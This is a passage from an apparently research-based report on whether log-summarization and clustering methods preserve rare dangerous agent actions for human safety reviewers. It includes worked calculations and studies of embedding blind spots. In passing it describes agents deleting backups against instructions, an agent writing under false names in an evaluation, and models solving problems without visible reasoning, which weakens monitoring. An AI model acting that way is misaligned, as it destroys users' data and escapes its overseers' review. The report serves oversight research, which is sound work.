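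A strict cut-off on similarity avoids this sudden switch. Galanis, Lampouras and Androutsopoulos use such a rule as a baseline in *Extractive Multi-Document Summarization with Integer Linear Programming and Support Vector Regression*. The program ranks sentences by importance but discards any whose similarity to an already selected sentence exceeds a threshold. With a threshold below 0.8, it selects 21 sentences from the example log, one from each group, however low the deletions rank, and leaves the other 29 places empty.

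### Small improvements under facility location

Facility location also includes a deletion at pick 21. The first test result adds 4,000 to the score, the first sentence from each smaller routine group adds 263 × 0.8 = 210.4, and the first deletion adds 2.4. By then a second test result would add nothing, because the first already matches all the others at 0.8.

This depends heavily on every similarity being exactly 0.8. Real test results vary, and a second one will match some of the others better than the first did. It beats a deletion if it adds more than 2.4 across the whole group, which means raising the average best match by

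2.4 / 5,000 = 0.00048

A rise from 0.8000 to 0.8005 is enough. In a group of 263, the average would have to rise by about 0.009, which is also small.

After one sentence from each routine group, the digest has 30 places left. Thirty more routine sentences would fill it if each added slightly more than 2.4, or about 72 in total. That is a small fraction of the gain still available, since the routine sentences could gain up to about 2,000 before every one had a perfect match. Facility location is therefore reliable only if the routine groups are extremely uniform or the program removes near-duplicates first.

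### What k-means does with three sentences

Selecting one sentence per cluster ignores cluster size, but the size of a group still affects how k-means forms the clusters. K-means needs real distances, so this calculation assumes that every embedding has length 1 and that a sentence has a similarity of 1 with itself. A group of n sentences then has a squared error of 0.2 × (n − 1) around its own centre, which is about 1,000 for the test results and 0.4 for the deletions.

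If k-means merges two clusters with a and b members, the total squared error rises by

ab / (a + b) × (squared distance between the two centres)

a formula that Weiss (2026), in *Small Is Not Dead*, uses to explain when removing a cluster is cheap. Merging the three deletions into a routine group of 263 costs 2.97 × 1.67, or about 4.9. The merge frees a centre that k-means can use elsewhere.

If all pairs in a group have a similarity of exactly 0.8, splitting the group barely reduces the total error (by only 0.2 for the test results), so the best clustering keeps the deletions in their own cluster. In a real log, the test results would probably have some structure, such as passes and failures or different parts of the code, so splitting them could reduce the error more. With 50 clusters, the choice is between 29 extra splits among the routine groups plus a cluster for the deletions, and 30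 extra splits with no cluster for the deletions. The deletions lose their cluster if the thirtieth split reduces the error by more than 4.9, or about 0.25% of the total of roughly 2,000.

K-means doesn't always find the best arrangement either. It only improves the centres it starts with, and if those are 50 sentences drawn at random, they include a deletion only 1.5% of the time. Otherwise the deletions start out assigned to another group's centre and can stay there. A common improvement, k-means++, makes distant sentences more likely to become starting centres. On the example log, it raises the chance of starting with a deletion to about 7% at most, because the 9,997 routine sentences together still outweigh the three deletions.

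K-means tends to produce clusters of similar size. In *K-means clustering versus validation measures*, Xiong, Wu and Chen (2006) measured this with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the cluster sizes divided by their mean. K-means clusters typically had values between about 0.3 and 1.0, whereas the groups in the example log have a value of about 2.2.

He (2024), in *Imbalanced Data Clustering using Equilibrium K-Means*, traces the tendency to the quantity that k-means minimises. With two clusters, the lowest squared error is the same as the highest value of

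N₁ × N₂ × (squared distance between the centres)

For 10,000 sentences, the product of the two cluster sizes, N₁ × N₂, is 25,000,000 for an even split and 29,991 for a split into 3 and 9,997. K-means would isolate the three sentences only if the squared distance between the cluster centres were more than 830 times as large as in the even split.

In *Adapting the Right Measures for K-means Clustering*, Wu, Xiong and Chen (2009) clustered a collection of sports documents whose class sizes had a coefficient of variation of 1.02. The resulting cluster sizes were more even, with a coefficient of 0.42. The paper also gives a constructed example of 50 documents in classes of 30, 10, 6, 2 and 2. Five clusters of ten documents each split the largest class into three and put both classes of two in the same cluster as the class of six. A program that selects the sentence nearest each cluster's centre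 would then probably select nothing from either class of two.

Entropy, purity and mutual information, three standard measures of clustering quality, do not detect this loss. All three give the five equal clusters a better score than an alternative that keeps the small classes visible. Clusters score well on these measures mainly when their members belong together, so dividing a large class does not worsen the score. A developer who used them to check a log summarizer could get a good score for a clustering that had lost the deletions.

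Other algorithms tend to produce clusters of very different sizes. According to *A Data Distribution View of Clustering Algorithms*, average-link hierarchical clustering usually produces cluster sizes with a coefficient of variation between 1.0 and 2.5. This method starts with each sentence in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters with the highest average similarity. On the example log, it merges all the sentences within each group before it joins any two groups. At 50 clusters, the deletions are still separate from the other sentences, so a summary with one sentence per cluster includes at least one deletion.

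### Programs that remove small clusters

E-means, a newer version of k-means in the FAISS software library for searching and clustering embeddings, removes small clusters by design. Every five batches of data, it removes each cluster with less than a tenth of the average number of members and uses the freed centre to split a larger cluster. In the example log with 50 clusters, the average is 200 sentences and the cut-off is 20, so a cluster of three sentences about deletions would be removed.

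Weiss tested this on artificial data with twenty groups of 2,000 points and three distant groups of 80. The starting centres included one on each distant group. In all ten runs, e-means had removed these three centres after five passes through the data. On a table of forest data with some very rare soil types, e-means with 256 clusters ended with an error 58% higher than ordinary k-means. With the removal step switched off, its error was 24% lower than that of k-means.

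The removal step helped on the embedding datasets Weiss tried. Small clusters there lay close to other clusters, so they were mostly redundant, and switching off the step raised the error by a few percent. Weiss's proposed fix keeps a small cluster if its centre is far from the others, but no small cluster in these datasets was far enough away to be kept. The fix would keep the deletions in the example log, where other groups are far away, unless their similarity to some routine group rose above about 0.43.

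Theory also gives some support for discarding small clusters. *Consistency and inconsistency in k-means clustering* (2025) examines whether the centres k-means finds in a sample converge to the true centres as the sample grows. If some clusters are moderately unbalanced, an analyst can discard them and the remaining clusters will be meaningful. If even one cluster is extremely unbalanced, all the clusters can be meaningless. Discarding small clusters is sound when estimating the main structure of a dataset, but it may remove the cluster a safety reviewer is looking for.

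### Noise labels in density clustering

Density clustering finds regions where many texts lie close together and labels the rest as noise. HDBSCAN, a widely used algorithm of this kind, has a minimum cluster size, which is 5 by default in the software library scikit-learn. With that default, the three deletions cannot form a cluster. A program that takes one sentence per cluster would show 20 routine sentences and no deletion, even with room for 30 more sentences.

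Analysts often set the minimum much higher. *FinTextSim* (2025) clusters sentences from financial reports with a minimum of 1,250 to favour global topics over local ones. At that setting, only the test results in the example log would form a cluster. The other 5,000 sentences, including all nineteen smaller routine groups, would become noise. *Investigating Thematic Patterns and User Preferences in LLM Interactions using BERTopic* (2025), which clusters conversations with language models, also sets the minimum well above the default to keep the topics broad.

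Sentences labelled as noise can still be shown to reviewers. *A Dynamic Framework for Semantic Grouping of Common Data Elements* (2025), which clusters definitions of data fields with a minimum of 20, notes that outliers can signal rare events and lists several of them for inspection. If HDBSCAN labelled only the three deletions in the example log as noise, that label would separate them from every other sentence in the log.

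The noise category can be so large that a small random sample from it will probably miss a rare group. In *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential*, Ichikawa, Sugano and colleagues (2026) used HDBSCAN to cluster 1.2 million texts from the social network X, with a minimum cluster size of 100, and it labelled 57.7% of them as noise. If the same share of the example log were noise, 50 random sentences from that category would include a deletion only about 2.6% of the time.

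Analysts may also remove the outlier label afterwards. Ichikawa and colleagues attached every text to its nearest cluster, however distant. They caution that a cluster's label therefore describes only its core, and they don't use the clusters to estimate how common each kind of content is. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026), a study of a social network for AI agents, reports that 39.7% of comments and 49.9% of posts were outliers before it reassigned each one to its nearest topic. A reviewer reading the resulting topic list could not tell which items had been outliers.

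### How odd but harmless lines crowd out the rare group

Farthest-first selection finds the deletions because it ignores group size. With embeddings of length 1, two sentences from different groups are √2 (about 1.41) apart, while two from the same group are 0.63 apart. Each of the first 21 picks therefore comes from a new group, and a deletion appears by pick 21.

Real logs also contain junk, such as truncated output, corrupted characters and long random identifiers. Suppose the example log gains 200 garbled lines that resemble nothing else, not even each other. Farthest-first now sees 221 groups and has room for 50. If every group is equally likely to win a tie, the chance of including a deletion is

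50 / 221 ≈ 23%

If the program breaks ties by drawing a random sentence instead of a random group, the chance is about 38%. It tends to draw from the large routine groups early, which leaves about 30 places for the garbled lines and the three deletions.

Both figures assume exact ties, which are unlikely in practice. A deletion is still a valid command and probably resembles other commands somewhat, whereas a garbled line may barely resemble them. If all 200 garbled lines are even slightly farther away than the deletions, they fill the digest before any deletion is selected.

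Any rule that treats all groups equally can flood in this way. The diversity term with equal rewards also leaves 221 groups tied. Galanis and colleagues' main method measures diversity by the number of different word pairs in the summary. This could favour garbled text, which is full of pairs that occur nowhere else. He describes a similar problem with clustering algorithms, which become more sensitive to outliers when they give small clusters extra weight.

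Lowering the minimum cluster size in HDBSCAN has the same drawback. Scikit-learn's *Demo of HDBSCAN clustering algorithm* clusters 750 points from four true groups. HDBSCAN finds four clusters with a minimum of 5 or 25, but 91 with a minimum of 3. The backup deletions need a minimum of 3, but taking one sentence from each of 91 clusters would exceed the budget of 50.

A slight preference for larger groups helps rank a rare group above isolated junk. Under facility location, a garbled line adds 0.8 to the score and the first deletion selected adds 2.4, so the deletion comes first. MMR also ranks the deletion higher when λ is above zero and below the switching point, because the deletion has two similar neighbours and the garbled line has none. This advantage disappears if the junk repeats. Thirty kinds of corrupted line, with four copies of each, would come before the deletions under both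 rules and fill the rest of the budget.

### Overlapping groups and larger logs

The most favourable assumption in these calculations is that the deletions resemble nothing else. Suppose instead that one routine group of 263 consists of harmless deletions, and that each has a similarity of 0.7 to the dangerous ones. The same rules then give much weaker results:

- In MMR, the weight λ has to be below about 0.21, instead of 0.667, for a dangerous deletion to beat another test result.
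- Under facility location, the first dangerous deletion adds 0.3 to the score instead of 2.4.
- Merging the dangerous deletions into the harmless group costs k-means about 0.8 instead of 4.9.
- In farthest-first selection, the dangerous deletions are 0.77 from the nearest selected sentence instead of 1.41. They still enter at pick 21, but thirty routine sentences at a greater distance would keep them out.

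The overlap does not help CoRank select the dangerous deletions sooner. If the link threshold is below 0.7, all 266 deletions form one community, and the dangerous ones have the lowest weighted degree in it, so CoRank still makes more than 9,800 picks before reaching them. Very small groups can also disappear when the program merges communities. In the ten-node example from Siddiqui and colleagues, none of the four two-node sets remained a separate community after merging.

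The example log also makes the deletions easier to keep because it has only 20 routine groups. MMR and facility location visit new groups in order of size, so with 50 or more routine groups, they would leave the deletions out of the digest even if λ were low and every group were uniform. Farthest-first would have more groups than places in the digest, with or without garbled lines.

### Results for the example log

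The table uses the original log, without garbled lines or overlap.

| Selection rule | Pick at which the first deletion appears | Deletion in a 50-sentence digest? |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | About 2,500 on average | 1.5% chance |
| LexRank | All sentences tie | 1.5% chance if ties break at random |
| Link count, uncapped coverage or density method | 9,998 | No |
| CoRank | 9,938 to 9,958 | No |
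| Diversity term, reward based on similarity, one cluster per group | 836 | No |
| Diversity term, reward based on similarity, one cluster per five sentences | 9,998 | No |
| Diversity term, equal rewards, one cluster per group | 21 or earlier | Yes |
| Capped coverage, α = 0.002 | 30 | Yes, by a tiny margin |
| Capped coverage plus diversity term, one cluster per group | 617 | No |
| MMR, λ above 0 and below about 0.667 | 21 | Yes |
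| MMR, λ from about 0.667 to 0.975 | 5,020 | No |
| MMR, λ above about 0.975 | 9,998 | No |
| Importance ranking with a similarity cut-off below 0.8 | 21 or earlier | Yes |
| Facility location | 21 | Yes, if routine groups are very uniform |
| One sentence per k-means cluster | No fixed order | Only if the deletions keep their own cluster |
| One sentence per average-link cluster | No fixed order | Yes |
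| One sentence per HDBSCAN cluster, minimum size 5 | Never | No |
| Farthest-first | 21 or earlier | Yes |

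## Can text similarity separate a dangerous line from a harmless one?

Text similarity can only partly separate a dangerous line from a harmless one. Every selection rule works from similarity scores. Most of the calculations above gave the dangerous deletions a similarity of 0 to everything else, but real dangerous commands often share most of their words with harmless ones. Embeddings should help, since developers train them to capture meaning, but in tests they also depend heavily on wording.

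### Commands that differ by one word

Suppose an agent runs `rm -rf /home/maria/tmp`, which deletes a temporary folder, and later runs `rm -rf /home/maria`, which deletes everything Maria has stored on the machine. The Jaccard similarity that CoRank uses for links also works for words. It divides the number of distinct words shared by both lines by the number of distinct words in either.

If the program splits the text at spaces and slashes, the first command has five words (rm, -rf, home, maria and tmp) and the second has four of them. The overlap is 4/5, or 0.8. The table compares this pair with three others.

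| First command | Second command | Overlap | Same effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `rm -rf /home/maria/tmp` | `rm -rf /home/maria` | 0.80 | No |
| `rm -rf /home/maria/tmp` | `find /home/maria/tmp -delete` | 0.43 | Yes |
| `cp prod.db test.db` | `cp test.db prod.db` | 1.00 | No |
| `rm -rf /tmp/*` | `rm -rf /tmp /*` | 1.00 | No |

The `find` command deletes the same temporary folder in a different way, yet its overlap is only about half that of the dangerous command. In the third pair, `cp` copies the first file over the second, so one order refreshes a test database and the other overwrites the live database with test data. In the last pair, the extra space makes the command target every top-level folder on the machine.

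A keyword list would not help with the first pair, because every word in the dangerous command also appears in the harmless one. A stricter pattern that checks where the path ends could distinguish them, but someone would have to think of it beforehand.

If the digest already contains the harmless deletion, a program that uses maximal marginal relevance (MMR) subtracts a penalty from each remaining line for its similarity to the lines already selected. With λ at 0.5, the dangerous deletion has a relevance of 0.3 and a similarity of 0.8, so it scores 0.15 − 0.40, or −0.25. A progress note with a relevance of 0.1 and a similarity of 0.1 scores 0. The program therefore picks the progress note over the deletion of Maria's files, which loses points for its similarity to the harmless deletion.

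If the program had picked the dangerous command first, it would have treated the harmless one as the repeat. But an agent that routinely clears temporary folders produces many harmless deletions for each dangerous one, so the program will usually pick a harmless one first.

Removing near-duplicates before selection carries the same risk, because it could discard the dangerous line. Facility location needed either this step or very uniform groups to work reliably on the example log.

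*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) tested a filter of this kind from LangChain, a toolkit for building AI applications. By default, the filter treats two documents as redundant when the cosine similarity of their embeddings reaches 0.95. When two texts disagreed, it silently dropped one of them 20% to 90% of the time. The test used only 80 pairs in total, so this range is a rough guide at best.

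### Negation and other small edits

Changing one word can reverse an instruction, while restating it faithfully often means changing nearly every word. In Frias's texts, reversals had an average word overlap of about 0.72 with the original, and full faithful rewrites had about 0.06. A similarity score that tracks wording will therefore tend to rank a reversal as closer to the original than a faithful rewrite.

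Frias also audited a "drift guard" from a working AI system, which compares a rewritten instruction with the original and is meant to flag the rewrite if the meaning has changed too much. It flagged none of 56 rewrites that changed the meaning. One of them changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" for patients with chest tightness, yet the two versions had a cosine similarity of 0.96. The guard did worst on changes of quantity and on weakened obligations, such as "must" becoming "should".

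Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, measured the effect of negation on a larger collection of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. Cao used a program to negate the first sentence of each pair, then checked whether the original sentence's embedding was closer to that of its negation or that of its partner. Averaged across the models, the negation was closer for 99% of pairs rated dissimilar. It was closer for 52% of pairs rated roughly similar and about 23% of pairs rated nearly equivalent.

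Grouping a sentence with its negation is reasonable when clustering news by topic, because both are about the same thing. But in a log, "the backup finished" and "the backup did not finish" would probably be in the same cluster, and a digest with one line per cluster would show only one of them.

The problem comes partly from how the models learn. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) points out that embedding methods learn what words mean from the text around them, and a statement and its negation tend to appear in similar contexts. In one example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), two long sentences about grant funding differed only in the words "very well" and had a cosine similarity of 0.96. Negating one of them raised the similarity to 0.98.

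Some embedding models respond more to a word that changes a sentence's meaning than to one that doesn't. Keuren, Ponsen and Bagheri (2026), in *Finding Meaning in Embeddings*, inserted a single word at random places in sentences, either "not" or an article such as "the". A good model should move the sentence's embedding further for "not". One Dutch model did this almost perfectly on short descriptions of job skills. With FastText, an older method, the articles moved the embedding further than the negations did. Another model, MPNet, seemed to react mainly to the shift in word positions. Most of the models tested are several years old.

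Frias's results also include the best evidence for embeddings. When reversals and faithful rewrites had the same word overlap, the two strongest model configurations ranked the faithful rewrite above the reversal 79% to 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so the embeddings hold some information about meaning. But word overlap isn't held equal in real logs, and the drift guard still performed at about chance when it was switched to one of these stronger models.

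### Numbers and names

Whether a log line is dangerous often depends on a number in it. The command `chmod 644` lets other users read a file, while `chmod 777` lets anyone on the machine change it. An agent may delete 3 records as routine cleanup, but a deletion of 30,000 may mean it has emptied a customer database.

*Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 embedding models on 1,000 financial questions, each with two answers that differed only in a number. For "Who owns over 15% of the company?", the answers might be that Alice owns 20% or that she owns 5%. A model was correct if it placed the right answer closer to the question. Average accuracy was 54%, against 50% for guessing. Models built on large language models scored 56%, against 51% for older types. The best single result was 74%, on numbers such as 0.8, while average accuracy on four-digit whole numbers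 was exactly 50%.

Newer models don't clearly solve this. Opitz and Michail (2026), in *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, tested 24 models on short phrases such as "5 meters" and "8 meters". The models had to pick which of two measurements was closer to a third. They were right 68% of the time on average, and the best model was right 75% of the time. Two of the most popular models rated 2.5 metres as more similar to 7.5 metres than to 3 metres, apparently because both numbers end in ".5". Larger and more recent models weren't consistently better.

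Training on the right examples can help. *TabEmbed* (2026) tested whether similarity to a phrase such as "Revenue greater than 500" rises once a value passes 500. A standard Qwen3 embedding model's scores often barely reflected whether the condition was met. Scores from a model trained on tables reflected this much better.

Two lines can also name the same people or systems but differ on who did what. The `cp` commands above are an extreme case. *Focus On Facts* (2026) describes an embedding model trained to react to changed facts, but shared names could still outweigh an error in how the text related them. Fixing this may make a model worse at other things. *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (2026) concerns edits such as swapped subjects and objects, moved modifiers and negation. According to its title, models trained to notice these edits generalise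 less well in ordinary search.

### From prose to commands

These tests used prose, tables and short phrases, so they are indirect evidence about commands and server output. Commands may well be harder, because a single slash or space can determine which files are deleted, while an English sentence usually contains several clues to its meaning. An embedding model trained on a lot of code might pick up such details, but a developer would need to test it on matched pairs like those in the table before relying on it.

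A similarity as high as Frias found would defeat even the rules that did well on the example log. Suppose a dangerous line has a similarity of 0.96 to a harmless one. With embeddings of length 1, the distance between them is

√(2 − 2 × 0.96) ≈ 0.28

Two lines of test results in the example log are 0.63 apart, so once the digest includes the harmless twin, farthest-first selection would pick every remaining routine line before the dangerous one.

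### How much text to compare at once

A better embedding model would not solve every case. If Maria has left the company and an administrator asks the agent to remove her files, `rm -rf /home/maria` is the correct command. The harmless command is then the same string as the dangerous one, so their embeddings are identical and their similarity is exactly 1. Only the earlier request distinguishes them, as with the backup deletions.

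The obvious answer is to compare larger pieces of text. Dubois and colleagues distinguish signals in a single message, in a whole transcript, and across a population of transcripts. As a compromise for human readers, they suggest looking at about five turns before and after a moment of interest, which can be more useful than reading the entire transcript.

Larger units take much longer to read. The table assumes 15 words for a log sentence, 100 for a message and 10,000 for a transcript, and a reading speed of 250 words a minute.

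| Unit in the digest | Time to read 50 of them | Does the reader see the request behind a deletion? |
|---|---|---|
| Log sentence | 3 minutes | Only if the program selects it separately |
| Message | 20 minutes | Only if the program selects it separately |
| Message with five on either side | 3 hours 40 minutes | If it is within five messages |
| Whole transcript | 33 hours | Yes |

Larger units also make a dangerous line harder for the program to find. Suppose it represents a transcript by the average of its message embeddings. If 3 of 400 messages record the deletion of a backup, they contribute less than 1% of that average. The result will be almost the same as the average for a successful clean-up job, so the program may discard the transcript as a repeat. Shorter units reduce this problem but hide the context the reader needs, so no single unit size works for both the program and the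 reader.

One way around this is to find signals in small units and judge them together. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, had two language models look for failures in conversations with ChatGPT. When the models judged whole transcripts directly, their agreement was 0.62 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When models first tagged each turn for 63 specific signals, such as a user expressing frustration, and then judged the conversation from a short report of the tags, agreement rose to 0.84. It fell to 0.77 when the full transcript was added to the report.

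This suggests that turn-level signals are easier to judge consistently, though the models could agree and still be wrong. In the second approach, both models worked from the same report, which would make their answers more similar even if the report had left something out.

Some harms can't be seen in any single transcript, however long. A click farm, which sells fake online engagement, can ask a model for thousands of comments through requests that each look ordinary. A redundancy penalty is especially unhelpful here because it keeps one request and removes the others, so the reviewer doesn't see the repetition, which is the main evidence of harm.

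### When unusual behaviour looks unusual

Dangerous behaviour often comes with unusual text, like the messages that an agent wrote under false names in AISI's halted evaluation. Even the backup deletions in the example log would stand out if the word "backup" appeared nowhere else. The word weight from the earlier section, log(N / n), using natural logarithms, is 0.7 for a word in all 5,000 test results, 3.6 for a word in one smaller routine group, and 8.1 for a word found only in the three deletions. Ranking lines by their rarest word would then put the deletions near the top.

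Engineers who run large computer systems use the same idea in log anomaly detection, which flags lines or sequences that differ from a system's normal output. A typical program first replaces the variable parts of each line, such as numbers, file paths and addresses, with placeholders, which reduces thousands of different lines to a much smaller set of message templates. It then counts the templates, or learns the order in which they usually appear, and flags anything new or out of place. This suits conventional software, which prints messages that programmers wrote in advance, so an unfamiliar message often indicates a new condition.

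This method transfers less well to AI agents. The placeholders would turn every deletion above into `rm -rf [path]`, erasing the path, which was the only part that made one of them dangerous. If the program keeps the paths, garbled lines become a problem again. A string that occurs once in 10,000 lines has a weight of 9.2, so 50 such lines would fill the digest ahead of the deletions. Agents also write new prose in every run, which makes a lot of harmless text look unfamiliar. A method that learns the order of events may work better. If an agent normally lists a folder before deleting it, three deletions with no listing could stand out even though each command looks routine.

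Some useful outliers lie outside the text, such as successful runs with suspiciously few steps. Dubois and colleagues recommend looking at these runs because the model may have found an unintended shortcut. They also describe simple searches for standard error messages such as "permission denied", which work because the wording is always the same.

Keyword searches can miss refusals. The same guide describes a test of whether refusals were lowering scores in a set of cybersecurity exercises. The team built a scanner, an automated check that reads every transcript for a stated pattern, and had it look for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". It found a few cases, but people reading the transcripts found clear refusals that used none of the obvious keywords.

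The conversation around a failure may not reveal it either. Potts and Sudhof used a language model to check 100,000 conversations from 2023 and 2024 for failures. It flagged 63% of them, mostly for unhelpful or wrong answers rather than dangerous acts. In 79% of those failures, the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. When they had four newer models answer 2,000 of the prompts, failures were much less common, but most were still invisible in this sense.

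More encouragingly, only ten of the conversations with failures in the same data went into the category for cases with no overt or implicit signal. The evidence was nearly always in the transcript, and a language model that read each turn with specific questions could find it. A similarity score is computed without such questions, so it can't tell a wrong answer from a right one on the same subject.

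### Reasoning that is missing from the log

A digest can contain only what the log contains, and models increasingly do difficult work without writing it down. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the team expected.

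One of AISI's tests used mathematics problems that models had to solve without any written working. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Models tested earlier could only solve problems estimated to take up to about 6 minutes.

This matters most when a reviewer needs to know why an agent did something. If the agent that deleted the backup had written "the backup is the largest folder, so I'll remove it despite the instruction", that sentence would be far better for a digest than any of the three commands. If it worked this out without writing it down, the log still records the deletions, but neither a digest nor the full transcript would include the reasoning.

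## What have experiments found that summaries leave out?

Nobody appears to have published a direct test of extractive selection on AI model logs. In such a test, researchers would run a selection rule over logs in which they know where every dangerous item is, then count how many reach the summary. The existing evidence comes mostly from tweets, opinion surveys, court records and medical notes.

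Existing experiments can show whether summaries tend to lose small groups or serious details, but they can't provide a recall figure for logs. Dangerous log lines are both rare and important, and most studies test only one of these properties. In many newer studies, a language model wrote the summaries, so the results provide little evidence about any particular rule for selecting text.

### Server logs and simulated agents

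Research on ordinary computer logs addresses a fairly similar problem. *LLM4Log* (2026), a review of language models for log analysis, describes extractive log summarization as selecting representative lines or message templates, as a digest does. It also describes work in which people scored a model's explanations of logs by hand, because automatic measures capture usefulness and correctness poorly. But a person may find a summary clear and useful without knowing that a line is missing.

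*From Actions to Words* (2025) covers simple agents that learn by trial and error in simulated worlds. A language model described how each agent behaved, and experts judged about 82% of its points correct. None of the experts recognised one point, that an agent frequently checked for walls. The 82% is precision, the share of a summary's points that are correct, so a summary could score 100% and still omit the one event that mattered. The study also measured recall, but its summaries describe how an agent generally acts, and a single dangerous act among thousands of ordinary ones would probably not belong in such a description.

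### Tweets from smaller groups

The best-known tests of what extractive programs leave out are older studies of fairness. In *Summarizing User-generated Textual Content*, Dash, Shandilya and colleagues (2018) tested whether a summary of tweets represents the different groups of people who wrote them. They used 4,037 tweets about the allergy drug Claritin, 2,120 about the 2016 US presidential election and 488 about the #MeToo movement. Each summary contained 50 tweets, which is also the budget in the example log.

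Dash and colleagues compared eight existing programs. LexRank and ClusterRank rank tweets using a network, SumBasic and LUHN favour tweets with frequent words, and LSA and DSDR use matrix methods to pick tweets that represent the rest. The other two are neural networks trained on news articles. They also built DiCoSumm, which combines Lin and Bilmes's square-root diversity reward with uncapped coverage. The table shows how many of the 50 places went to three of the groups.

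| Program | Men, Claritin (38% of tweets) | Men, #MeToo (44%) | Neutral, election (7%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional share | 19.0 | 21.8 | 3.6 |
| ClusterRank | 17 | 26 | 3 |
| DSDR | 19 | 18 | 3 |
| LexRank | 16 | 16 | 3 |
| LSA | 15 | 30 | 6 |
| LUHN | 16 | 28 | 3 |
| SumBasic | 23 | 23 | 0 |
| Neural network (RNN) | 17 | 27 | 1 |
| Neural network (CNN) | 20 | 27 | 1 |
| DiCoSumm | 13 | 20 | 4 |

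The neutral election tweets are the closest thing here to a rare group. The eight existing programs selected 2.5 of them on average, compared with a proportional share of 3.6, and SumBasic selected none. A random sample of 50 would contain none only about 2% of the time. The two neural networks selected one neutral tweet each, which is weaker evidence of underrepresentation because a random sample would contain one or none about 11% of the time.

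The smaller group isn't always under-represented. In the #MeToo data, where the groups are nearly equal, six of the eight existing programs gave men more than their share. DiCoSumm gave men only 13 of the 50 places in the Claritin summary, the fewest of any program in that comparison, but it slightly over-represented the neutral election tweets. Dash and colleagues also found that the same program could favour different groups at different summary lengths.

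One reason for this unevenness may be that the groups are defined by who wrote the tweets rather than by what the tweets contain. Men and women writing about the same drug presumably use many of the same words, so a program that compares words can't separate the two groups. The deletions in the example log resemble only each other, so a selection rule handles them as one group.

The missing tweets were neither very rare nor unimportant by the study's own standard. Tweets by men and women about Claritin were of similar quality, with about eight informative words each, and the annotators thought the two groups mostly expressed different opinions. However, the study counted how many tweets from each group appeared in the summaries, not which facts the summaries included. An earlier analysis of the Claritin tweets had found that women mentioned serious side effects, such as heart palpitations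 and shortness of breath, and men did not. A summary could include a full share of women's tweets and still omit those side effects.

#### What quotas did to the scores

Dash and colleagues then added quotas to DiCoSumm that gave each group either equal space or space in proportion to its share of the source. They compared the results with summaries that three people had made by selecting tweets. The table gives ROUGE-1 recall, which is based on shared words.

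| Tweets | No quota | Equal quota | Proportional quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claritin | 0.548 | 0.560 | 0.572 |
| Election | 0.359 | 0.368 | 0.376 |
| #MeToo | 0.563 | 0.616 | 0.631 |

The quotas raised the score every time. When the team instead applied quotas to the rankings from existing programs, the score sometimes rose and sometimes fell. With equal quotas on the #MeToo tweets, LexRank's score rose from 0.285 to 0.511, while ClusterRank's fell from 0.550 to 0.499.

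The election figures show that quotas need not make a summary worse, but also that a developer who checked only ROUGE would hardly notice whether a small group was present. The equal quota raised the number of neutral tweets from 4 to 16, almost a third of the summary, and the ROUGE score changed by less than 0.01.

Quotas also require someone to know which group each tweet belongs to. When Dash and colleagues deliberately mislabelled 30% of the #MeToo authors, the equal quota produced an average of 29 tweets by women and 21 by men. Without a quota the split was 30 to 20, so the labelling errors removed most of the benefit.

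The proportional standard itself fits logs badly. Three deletions among 10,000 log sentences have a proportional share of

50 × 0.0003 = 0.015 places

in the digest. A summary that left them out would be almost perfectly fair in this sense.

Later work does more than count places. *Fair Summarization* (2024) forms small sets of texts that contain the groups in the required ratio, then clusters these sets and selects one set from each cluster. *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization* (2024) measures how well a summary covers each group's content and allows for repetition in the source, since one sentence can represent many similar ones. In its tests of thirteen language models on news, tweets and reviews, most models over-represented certain opinions or attitudes. Larger models were fairer in four model families, but not consistently in the GPT and Llama 3.1 families.

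### Minority opinions and conflicting accounts

Two studies examined how language models summarise news sources that disagree. *Embrace Divergence for Richer Insights* (2023) had models summarise articles containing different information and found that they covered answers to "why" and "where" questions better than answers to most other questions. *GlobeSumm* (2024) used news in 26 languages and found that differences in perspective accounted for most of the models' errors with conflicting information. These summaries were supposed to keep the differences between sources, so losing them was a failure, but the lost information wasn't necessarily rare.

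*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested minority opinions more directly. The researchers asked 1,000 Americans about tariffs and another 1,000 about how AI has changed their lives, and had language models summarise each set of answers. A small model trained on thousands of human ratings then scored how well each summary represented each opinion, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its scores correlated only moderately with human judgment, at about 0.48, but the best general-purpose language model reached only about 0.20.

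The study defined a minority in two ways. It asked people whether they thought their opinion differed from most Americans', and the opinions of those who said yes scored up to 0.08 lower than the rest on tariffs and about 0.02 lower on AI. It also used embeddings to pick out the roughly 10% of answers that were most unlike their neighbours, which scored 0.03 lower on tariffs and 0.04 lower on AI. Random groups of the same size differed by only 0.001 to 0.002, so group size alone doesn't explain the gaps.

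The gap of 0.08 is larger than the difference in overall score between the best and worst of the 18 models in the main comparison, which was 0.072. Because the gap is an average, it doesn't show whether the summaries represented every minority opinion slightly less well or dropped a few completely and kept the others. Only dropping opinions completely would be a disaster for a safety reviewer.

The two definitions picked out almost entirely different people. Many who felt that they were in a minority had given fairly ordinary answers, such as saying they were unsure about tariffs and wanted more data. Many of the unusual answers came from people who didn't think of themselves as unusual. One wrote that tariffs help restart conversations about race, and another used AI to brew kombucha. The study gives every opinion equal weight, so by its standard these answers were somewhat rare and as important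 as any other. A log reviewer would want a summary to keep only some of the oddities, and wouldn't need one like the kombucha answer.

The study's main tests used up to 300 opinions. Summary quality improved until the model had about 100 opinions, then levelled off. The order of the opinions made no meaningful difference.

### Rare facts in court records

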